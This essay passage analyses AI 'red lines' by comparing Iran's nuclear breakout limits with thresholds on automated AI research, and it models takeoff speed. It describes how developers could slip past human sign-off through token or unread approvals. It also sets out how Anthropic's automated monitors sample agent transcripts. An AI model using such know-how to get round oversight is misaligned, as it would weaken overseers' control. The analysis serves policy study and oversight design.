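The formula shows how the limits produced that year. The permitted gas contained about 203 kg of uranium, enough to yield 7.6 kg at 90 per cent for some 530 units of work. Making the other 20 kg from natural uranium would take about 3,890 units. The permitted machines could do about 4,550 a year, so the whole job would take just under twelve months. With the same machines but enough 20 per cent uranium for a bomb, Iran would have needed about six weeks, so limiting machines alone would have achieved little.

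The negotiators began with the time that other governments would need to notice a breakout and respond, then set these limits on the ingredients to preserve that time, short of the point at which Iran would have a bomb. Going 10 kg over the stock limit would have gained Iran only days, so the other governments could answer a small violation without going to war. The main practical lesson for AI is that anyone drawing a line on research should first estimate how much time a response would take, then look for measurable inputs to limit well before the dangerous activity begins.

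The agreement also failed in a way no technical limit could have prevented. The United States, which had demanded the limits, withdrew in 2018 while Iran was still complying with them. From 2019 Iran exceeded them one after another. In February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors access to the workshops that made its centrifuges, according to the IAEA's report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). That April it began enriching to 60 per cent.

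### Iran at 60 per cent

American threats grew vaguer as Iran's uranium came closer to weapons grade. Brewer and Miller write in *A Redline for Iran?* that President Joe Biden promised Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office, and that his envoy said the United States would not sit idly by if Iran came "too close for comfort". Neither man defined "too close". Three years later, Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, was still urging American policymakers to work out how to identify, declare and enforce a line.

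The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025, which would have been enough for about ten bombs at 42 kg each. A plant limited to the 5,060 old centrifuges would have needed ten days to enrich one bomb's worth, and Iran by then had far more centrifuges and better ones. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. A ten-day breakout could be finished between monthly checks, but in practice inspectors were at Iranian sites almost daily.

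Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran had not enriched uranium to 90 per cent. Before the war the IAEA had reported "no indication" of a systematic effort to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. On 12 June, however, the agency's board had found Iran in non-compliance with its legally binding inspection agreement because of undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places.

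A deterrent threat includes an implied promise not to attack a state that stays on the permitted side. Iran stayed below weapons grade for four years and its enemies attacked it anyway. Defenders of the attacks can argue that a country ten days from a bomb's worth of uranium no longer had the safety margin that made the promise sensible. But the next government that wants the option of a bomb may decide that it is safer to finish one quickly, or to hide the work, than to stop just short. A state threatening to sabotage AI projects would risk the same reaction from its rivals if it attacked a project that was still using permitted, supervised automation.

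Inspectors lost more access in the events that followed than in the original dispute. The IAEA withdrew its staff from Iran by the end of June 2025, and in July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran stopped carrying out the agreement when the UN reimposed sanctions later that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In November, Iran declared the agreement terminated.

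American and Iranian negotiators were still meeting indirectly in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A preliminary deal in June to end the fighting left the nuclear terms for later, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). By the end of July, the think tank JINSA (2026) was calling the American framework "now-defunct". President Donald Trump said in early December that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would maintain its naval blockade, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

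The IAEA told its board in November 2026 that it still could not locate the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Its inspectors had entered only the Bushehr power plant since the second war began. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to visit it. They never got there, and the plant's exact location remains unconfirmed, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

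Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying the offer could tempt inspectors to spy, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Whether or not the accusation is true, a list of sites provided to reassure outsiders can also be used to choose targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to accept inspections so that rivals won't sabotage harmless datacentres by mistake. To accept them, a state would have to believe that inspections made an attack less likely, and Iran's experience gives it a reason to doubt that.

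Collective enforcement was slow. The IAEA's rules oblige its board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the board put this off in June and September 2025, according to the UK government (2026). It voted 23 to 3 to make the report in September 2026, 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant. China and Russia voted against, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. Even with a written rule, trained inspectors and a formal finding, the major powers did not agree on a response.

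### Whether attacks slow a programme

The oldest test case is Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel bombed in June 1981. The attack ended Iraq's hopes of using the reactor to make plutonium, the other material for nuclear bombs. But France had supplied the reactor, inspectors had access to it, and it was poorly suited to making plutonium unnoticed. After the bombing, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, but the bombing replaced a project that outsiders could watch with one they couldn't.

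Syria is the strongest example for the opposing view. Israel destroyed a reactor there in September 2007 and said nothing publicly about it for years, which let the Syrian government avoid retaliating. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. It was a single site that depended on North Korean help, so Syria could not easily replace it.

Stuxnet, an act of sabotage short of bombing, only delayed Iran's enrichment program. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them within months, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. The delay may have been worthwhile, since the sabotage killed no one and started no war, but it also showed Iran that it needed to protect its equipment better. Under the earlier calculation on yearly sabotage, the saboteur would have had to repeat this success against a harder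 target.

The 2025 strikes did more damage. In November 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said they had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get nuclear weapons, although a country with Iran's level of knowledge can rebuild. In October 2026 he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This is evidence that the strikes worked against the known plants, but it is little evidence about any hidden plants or the missing uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* concludes that the strikes severely damaged the plants but did not weaken Iran's resolve to keep a nuclear programme.

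Attacks also affect where states build. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Iran had put sites underground because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The explanation is plausible, though he had an interest in blaming the attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a large datacentre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and might leave it exposed to hackers and insiders. A state that feared sabotage enough might build underground anyway.

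### China, North Korea and the lines that held

In 1963, as American officials debated crippling China's nuclear programme, President John F. Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on whether he would help stop China or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not shift the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which part of the programme was further along.

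The United States did state a limit for North Korea. In 1994 it prepared plans to strike the reactor complex at Yongbyon, but negotiated a freeze on plutonium production instead. The freeze collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President George W. Bush said in 2003 that he would not tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and the response was sanctions. By 2018 most nuclear experts thought it was too late to reverse the programme, according to a review by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

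Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, and the attackers thought they could bear any retaliation. China was too large to attack lightly and North Korea could shell Seoul, and neither was attacked. This pattern is a bad sign for a red line between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, because it suggests that a government may spend years preparing to enforce a limit and still decide that it can live with a violation. The Iranian precedent that Hendrycks and Khoja cite is one of the easier cases. They could reply that superintelligence would threaten a nuclear power's survival in a way that a few Chinese bombs did not, but that depends on the disputed claim that a recursion would bring dominance.

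Some nuclear lines did hold. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up plans for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and both agreed. The United States was targeting a distinct kind of building, years before either country could have built a bomb. Both also relied on the United States for protection, so the threat to withdraw support was serious. Similar pressure helped stop Pakistan from getting a reprocessing plant from France, but Pakistan built its bomb with enriched uranium instead.

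Vague wording let other states argue that they had not crossed a line. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador suggested to American officials that a weapon it had neither tested nor announced would not count as introduced. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. In each case the United States could have disputed the wording, but it had other reasons to keep good relations.

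Research on nuclear red lines traces such failures to four weaknesses. A line may be arbitrary, so that a small step past it seems too trivial to punish. It may also be imprecise, as with the word "introduce", impossible to verify, or incomplete, as when a ban on reprocessing leaves enrichment open. No nuclear line was free of all four. The line at weapons-grade uranium was clear and measurable, but it left little time to respond. The 3.67 per cent limit was more arbitrary, since nothing special happens at that level, but it left much more time and inspectors monitored compliance.

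### What AI research offers instead

Two laboratories that measure the same uranium sample should agree on its mass and enrichment level. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. Inspectors can count chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computation used to make a model and its performance on standard tests. But a recursion depends on whether people are directing the research, which inspectors cannot determine by counting chips. The same chips can serve customers one day and run automated research the next, whereas Iran would have found it much harder to pass off most of its 60 per cent enriched uranium as ordinary fuel.

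A limit on chips would also weaken with time. The 193 units of work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium do not change, because physics sets them. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls as researchers find better methods, and a recursion would be intended to make it fall faster. Any numerical cap would therefore need regular tightening, and each revision would reopen the bargaining. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the wider problem when they recommend AI-assisted inspections for a far future in which AI development needs fewer computing resources.

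The comparison with enrichment holds best for physical inputs. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, much as few countries could once make centrifuges, and the largest datacentres are hard to conceal. Limits like those in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could therefore apply to these inputs rather than to the final activity. The comparison no longer holds once a model exists. Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium can't be duplicated, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so a rival that had lost track of the weights could not be reassured by finding one copy.

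AI has nothing like the IAEA's treaty rights, cameras and accounting rules, and proposals for inspecting datacentres are much newer. Even in the nuclear case, inspectors mattered more for preventing concealment than for supporting a breakout timetable. Experts at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy argued during Trump's first term that inspectors would spot an open breakout within days, so Iran was more likely to try a covert "sneakout". They advised the United States to put continued access ahead of arbitrary breakout timelines. For AI, this is a reason to secure some access early, even in exchange for a looser limit, because a precise limit on activities that nobody can observe would not protect anyone.

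A sequence of checkpoints may also help less than it appears to. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Joint American-Israeli Redline on Iran’s Nuclear Program* disputes the American assumption that the United States could detect and stop Iran at each step towards a bomb, because the steps can overlap. In 1944 the United States began designing the Hiroshima bomb only four months after it started enriching the uranium. An AI developer could likewise build its datacentres, train its research systems and improve its security at the same time. Removing the last human reviewers might then take very little additional work, just as going from 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade takes only the final 2 per cent of the enrichment work.

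That resemblance is only an analogy, because AI has no equivalent of the separative-work formula. Nobody can yet calculate how close a developer is to a recursion when AIs do half or nine-tenths of its research. Iran's opponents disagreed about its intentions and about how long it would take to build a device, but they could start from roughly the same estimate of how fast it could enrich. Governments judging an AI project would have to argue about the breakout time itself, which Hendrycks and Khoja put at "months to years" and one of their critics puts at days to weeks.

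## Writing the threshold so that gradual automation cannot slip past it

The wording of the red line sets the starting point for any estimate of breakout time. Hendrycks and colleagues chose "fully autonomous" AI research and development. The word "fully" makes the limit easy to state but also easy to avoid, because a developer can keep a few people involved without giving up much speed.

Suppose one developer's AIs design, run and interpret every experiment, while a committee of people meets each January to choose the year's goals. Another developer requires an employee to approve every training run, but the employee approves hundreds a day without reading the plans. A third has automated everything except data collection, which its staff could hand over to AIs within a week. If any human involvement is enough to rule out a recursion, none of the three has begun one, but disregarding token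 involvement requires somebody to decide how much is token. The longer definition, in which AIs design the next generation "without human researchers", leaves open whether the committee members are researchers.

### Salami tactics and the fait accompli

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining shaped nuclear strategy, illustrated salami tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. He starts to wade and goes a little deeper while his parents consider whether wading is different. When they object, he argues that he keeps going back and forth, so it averages out. Soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. At each stage, punishing him would seem out of proportion to what he has just done.

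The political scientist Dan Altman has studied the larger version of this move, the fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain and leaves its opponent to either accept the loss or escalate. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat made a state give up territory. *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) examines the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin and the Western powers flew in supplies. Each side could stop the other's move only by firing first. A state looking for such a move will use any gap in its opponent's red line, so the arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable and incomplete red lines of nuclear history all gave opponents an opening.

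Wildeford and Delaney warned of salami tactics in AI development, and David Abecassis makes the objection more fully in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He expects the speed-up that AI gives to researchers to "increase smoothly over time", so no single step would justify saying that a developer has crossed the line. His first condition for a red line is that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it. Others must also be able to monitor the line, and the deterrer must be able to communicate it clearly.

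AI differs from the territorial cases because a developer can advance this way without meaning to. A government that occupies an island knows it is testing its neighbour, but engineers who hand one more task to a new model may only want to finish sooner. IFP, a Washington think tank, observes in an August 2026 report on research automation that each recent model release has led AI to take on more of the research. A rival therefore can't rely on signs of hostile intent to tell when the steps have together become dangerous.

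### How fast a supervised project could go

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of how much speed a developer could gain while staying on the permitted side. If AIs do a share f of the work and do it s times faster than people, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AIs that work 100 times faster do 90 days' worth of the work. The AIs finish their part in 0.9 days and people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days instead of 100. The table repeats the calculation with AIs doing other shares of the work.

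| Share of the work done by AIs | Speed-up | Share of the remaining time taken up by people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 99 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 92 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 50 | 50 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 | none |

A state where people still did a tenth of the work would thus come close to the tenfold speed-up in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, and a state where they did an eleventh would reach it. Neither state would have crossed a line drawn at full autonomy, so that line fails Abecassis's first condition.

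The last column shows that people still account for 92 per cent of the project's duration at a ninefold speed-up, so inspectors would find a building full of busy researchers. A limit on automation therefore has to measure AI's share of the work by how long that work would have taken people alone.

The formula also supports the proposal in one respect. The speed-up rises smoothly with f, but much faster near full automation. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does automating the last hundredth. If AIs took over another tenth of the work each year, starting from half, the speed-up would go from 2 to about 2.5, 3.3, 4.8 and 9, and then to 100 in the fifth year. Removing the last people could therefore be the largest single step, and a line there would mark a real jump in speed. But the work would already have accelerated a great deal by then, which a rival might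 find intolerable.

Computing power is the most important thing the formula leaves out. Researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and faster thinking doesn't make chips faster. Suppose 20 of the original 100 days are spent waiting. If people do 10 days of the remaining work and AIs do the other 70, the project takes 30.7 days, a speed-up of 3.3. If AIs do all the remaining work, it takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8. On these figures, full autonomy gains much less than it would without the waiting, so the exact wording of the line matters less too. But the waiting time isn't fixed. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits its AI, Claude, with helping to find ways to train and run models with fewer resources.

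The formula also assumes that people and AIs take turns. The project goes faster than the table suggests if the AIs do other work while they wait for a decision, and slower if people must check what the AIs produce. Doing research ten times faster also does not mean that AI improves ten times faster; takeoff speed is a separate question. The table is best read as showing how weak a constraint the word "fully" is, not as a forecast for any laboratory.

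### How much research AIs did by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

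Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, which requires an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Hendrycks and colleagues' red line corresponds roughly to AL5 throughout a laboratory. A developer could therefore raise the share that AI leads from 26 to 100 per cent and still be doing what the proposal calls AI-assisted research.

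A threshold based on the index would depend on how the index is made. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to rate that product's importance to the company. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the rise since February is too large to dismiss as noise, but a rival government would hardly accept such a rating as evidence of compliance. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators with access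 comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could repeat the rating independently.

Asking staff is not obviously more reliable. Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 risk report that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to tell models apart, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that on the original evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

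Figures for code are higher but less informative. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. It had put the share at over 80 per cent for May. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Third parties haven't verified the figures, which also serve as advertising for a product Anthropic sells.

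The 45 does not measure a speed-up. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offers a guess that engineers whose AIs write 90 per cent of the code might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Amdahl's law explains another part of the gap. As Claude wrote more, people had to review more, and human review came to limit Anthropic's output. The company called this a textbook example of the law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

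In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. On that evidence OpenAI was well short of an intelligence recursion. But the need for intervention will probably shrink task by task, so that an outsider could not name the day on which the intern became a researcher.

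The news site The Decoder describes one future that Anthropic has sketched, in which people keep control of the direction of research while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on that path. If it is right, a laboratory could multiply its output per person by a hundred or more under human supervision and remain on the permitted side of the threshold.

### Other ways to word the limit

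A better threshold would have to be clear, hard to evade and unlikely to prohibit ordinary research, but no candidate does well on all three.

| Threshold | Clarity | Ease of evasion | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Clear only if any human role counts | Easy, by keeping a token role for people | Few |
| Share of tasks done by AIs | Poor without an agreed task list | Moderate, by splitting or renaming tasks | Many at low shares, few near 100 per cent |
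| Human sign-off | Good on whether someone signed, poor on whether they understood | Easy, by approving without reading | Some, from routine automatic tuning |
| Number of AI researchers | Poor, since AIs differ in speed | Easy, by running fewer and faster AIs | Many |
| Computing power for internal research | Good on quantity, poor on purpose | Moderate, by disguising research as customer service | Many |
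| Measured speed-up | Poor without an agreed baseline | Moderate, by withholding results | Some, from faster progress with other causes |

The share of tasks that AIs do comes closest to what the Amdahl example measures, but it depends on how the tasks are divided. If AIs do nine of a laboratory's ten tasks, their share is 90 per cent. If the laboratory then splits the remaining human task into ten smaller ones, the share falls to 47 per cent, even though the AIs do the same work as before. Epoch AI has published a first list of the tasks that make up AI research, in six categories, partly because researchers otherwise extrapolate from whatever is easiest to measure. For a red line, both sides would have to agree on such a list and weight each task, for example by the time people needed for it in a base year. They would also have to agree on what to do when research changes and the old weights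 no longer fit.

Human sign-off has the strongest political precedent. In 2024 scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award, called for a rule that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Nominal approval slows a project much less than real approval does. Suppose AIs do all the original work at 100 times human speed, and people check it before the project moves on. If checking takes a tenth of the time people once needed to do the work, the project runs about nine times faster than before. If people cut the checking to a hundredth, it runs 50 times faster, although somebody still signs off on every result. A competitive developer would be under constant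 pressure to make that cut.

People also could not approve everything their AIs do. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks on their own. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for more than 17,000 people, and the company had about 5,300 employees. It uses automated monitors instead. One checks every action before the agent takes it, while another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people. Staff also supervise the tasks they assign. But a rule requiring human sign-off could only work for larger units, such as the plan for an experiment or the decision to train a new model.

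Hendrycks's "thousands" and his and Khoja's "huge fleet" imply a threshold based on the number of AI researchers. In August, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on the platform its staff use most. By number alone, the company would already have crossed the line while people were still supervising the work. The count is also easy to manipulate, because 300 AIs working at 100 times human speed do as much as 30,000 working at human speed. A minimum number is still useful because it would exempt a university group that lets one AI tinker with a small model.

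Regulators already use computing power and spending to decide which companies to watch. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that rules cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. These thresholds identify large developers but don't measure whether people or AIs direct the research. IFP suggests a more direct measure, the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. This is closer to the definition of a recursion, although a developer could evade it by having an employee put their name to an AI's design.

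Measuring automation by its monetary value can mislead in the same way. Anthropic calculated that the value of its own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. By September the value of that use was more than 250 times what it had been in January. If the red line were the point where a company's AI labour becomes worth more than its human labour, Anthropic would have crossed it in April, when Claude led only a small part of its research.

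A threshold based on measured speed-up would target what rivals fear, so it is the most attractive candidate in principle, but even well-informed observers disagree about whether a speed-up has happened. IFP reports that Anthropic's measurements put its recent models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Progress could also speed up because a company bought more chips, with little contribution from automation. Companies could publish better data, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the direct evidence is inside companies. Strange Attractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which summarises a proposal for 14 measures that companies could track, says that tests of research skill don't show how much research a company has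 actually automated.

There is also disagreement about what the threshold should measure. In Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, the equivalent of a million researchers speeds up progress only tenfold, so a limit on speed has to specify whether it means the amount of labour or the pace of results. Commenters on the Redwood Research blog have argued over a related distinction between AI that helps as much as faster staff would and AI that helps as much as a larger staff would. One found both definitions better than the alternatives but not ideal.

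Clymer and colleagues say that AIs automate most of a laboratory's research once it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff would halve output, the laboratory crosses this threshold when AI has doubled its speed. If computing power is the main constraint and the layoffs would cut output by only 30 per cent, a speed-up of about 1.4 times is enough. The test therefore gives a much earlier warning than a threshold set at full autonomy. But no laboratory will lay off half its researchers to run this test, so the result will always be an estimate.

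A second threshold covers the danger itself. AIs would cross it if they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from only "a handful of people with generic technical skills" and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. This handles the human role better than the word "fully" does, because it allows for a few people who contribute little. Its weakness is that it depends on what AIs could do if someone let them, which nobody would know for certain until the AIs had tried.

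Bills before the US Congress raise the same difficulty. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Models would cross this threshold before the dangerous activity begins, which leaves more time to respond. Abecassis sees three problems with setting a red line this early. Models become skilled at AI research as they become skilled at programming in general, so the limit would have to cover most advanced models. Developers can't predict how capable the next model will be. They can also make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools and further training. These uncertainties are a smaller problem for a reporting requirement than for a threat of sabotage.

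### Combining measures

Some of these weaknesses cancel out when a rule uses two measures together. A government might require a named person with the skill to judge experiments to read and approve the plan for each one above a stated amount of computing power. It might also require that people keep at least a tenth of the work on an agreed task list. Reviewing only experiments above the computing floor would keep approval manageable, and approval would tie the computing figure to the question of who directs the research. Under the Amdahl formula, reserving a tenth of the work for people would also cap the speed-up at tenfold, however fast the AIs became, unless the AIs could work ahead while people finished their share. Reserving a third would lower the cap to threefold.

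A developer would still look for gaps. It could divide a large experiment into pieces below the computing floor, so the rule would have to add related experiments together. It could also let AI systems do research without supervision for a week each month and report the average level of supervision, so the limit should apply to any short period. Each new measurement should be compared with one from a fixed starting date, because a comparison with the previous quarter would make every step look small.

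Another remedy in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is to divide the threat as well as the offence. A large threat against a small violation is hard to believe, but small responses to the first few violations show that more will follow. Small responses also reduce the harm from false alarms. IFP proposes that governments set thresholds for research automation and that developers who exceed one should move people and computing power into safety work or into putting existing AI to use. Clymer and colleagues go further, describing their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to show developers and officials when certain safeguards must be ready. A measurement too uncertain to justify sabotage could still justify a question, an inspection or a formal protest.

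### Precision and deliberate ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja treat a precise red line as one tool for shaping a rival's expectations, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks, and they would not try to close every gap in advance. They point out that the United States has never defined when it would answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, yet no cyberattack has taken down its power grid. They also point to the legal term "reasonable", noting that tax law, one of the few areas of law to avoid such terms, is particularly fragile.

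The legal comparison identifies a drawback of precise limits. A developer whose AIs do 89 per cent of the work has a complete defence under a 90 per cent limit, and developers could rearrange their work to stay within any of the limits in the table above. Under a looser standard, the same developer would have to worry about how its rival saw the whole project. That uncertainty might keep a cautious state well back from the line, whereas a published number would encourage it to operate just below the limit.

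However, the examples fit automated research less well than they first appear to. If a cyberattack blacked out a large part of the United States, everyone would know, and the only doubt would be whether it was bad enough to cross the line. A laboratory that gives its AIs a little more freedom each month causes no such event. Attackers' lack of interest may also explain the absence of a catastrophic attack on the grid as much as the ambiguity of the threat does. And ambiguity hasn't stopped lesser intrusions, such as the routine spying that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. If a vague limit on AI research deterred only the extreme case, it would still allow the supervised automation that might make a laboratory nine times faster.

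American policy on Taiwan shows that ambiguity is safest when it concerns the response rather than the red line. Abecassis notes that the United States doesn't say exactly what it would do if China attacked the island, but that the implicit red line, the start of a large-scale attack, is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues do the reverse for recursion, publishing a ladder of responses but defining the forbidden act loosely.

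Vague wording is also hard to explain to the companies that would have to obey it. A government that wanted to keep its developers within the limit would need to tell them what to avoid. "Reasonable" works in courts partly because judges have applied it to thousands of past cases, but there would be no past cases here. Hendrycks and Khoja say that when communication fails, early acts of escalation can themselves show that a rival has crossed a line. But a developer that learned of the limit by being sabotaged might conclude that the attacker would have struck anyway, much as Iran could after being bombed while its uranium was still below weapons grade.

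Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who reject "AGI" as too vague, expect governments to refine an ambiguous line through talks. One possible setting is the US dialogue with China on AI, which IFP recommends using to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. The two sides could start with specific cases rather than a definition, such as the committee that meets each January or the employee who approves plans without reading them, and each say whether it would regard them as crossing the line.

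## Working out how much time a crossing would leave

However a government words the red line, it can stop a rival's recursion only if it notices the crossing and responds before the rival's lead becomes decisive. The time available depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI capability rises once AIs do most or all of the research.

Hendrycks wrote that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could see and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, but they don't say which projections. Abecassis notes that others find it plausible that a recursion would happen too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute an estimate of "days to weeks" to him, but his essay gives no figure. Abecassis also argues that a state that waits until its rival deploys AIs capable of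 a recursion is responding at the last possible moment. AIs that a developer may legitimately use to write software could soon afterwards design a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

Neither essay contains a calculation of how much time a crossing would leave, but forecasters and economists have built a simple model that shows which assumptions lead to weeks and which to decades.

### The software feedback loop

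Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how fast AI would improve if AIs did all the research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They define software as everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training methods, data and the tools that let a model act. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

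In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the number of AIs that the chips can run. The first doubling takes two months. If the next needs three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each comes faster than the last, and in theory progress becomes infinite after eight months. But if every doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing.

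Eth and Davidson sum up the balance in a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady at 1 and slows down below it. To turn r into dates, let S be the level of software and E the research effort, and suppose that software grows at a rate proportional to

E^(rβ) / S^β.

The exponent β measures diminishing returns. If β is 1, each doubling of software makes the next proportional gain twice as hard to achieve. When AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in step with S, so each doubling takes 2^(β(1 − r)) times as long as the one before. The table gives the times in months if β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

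| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 |
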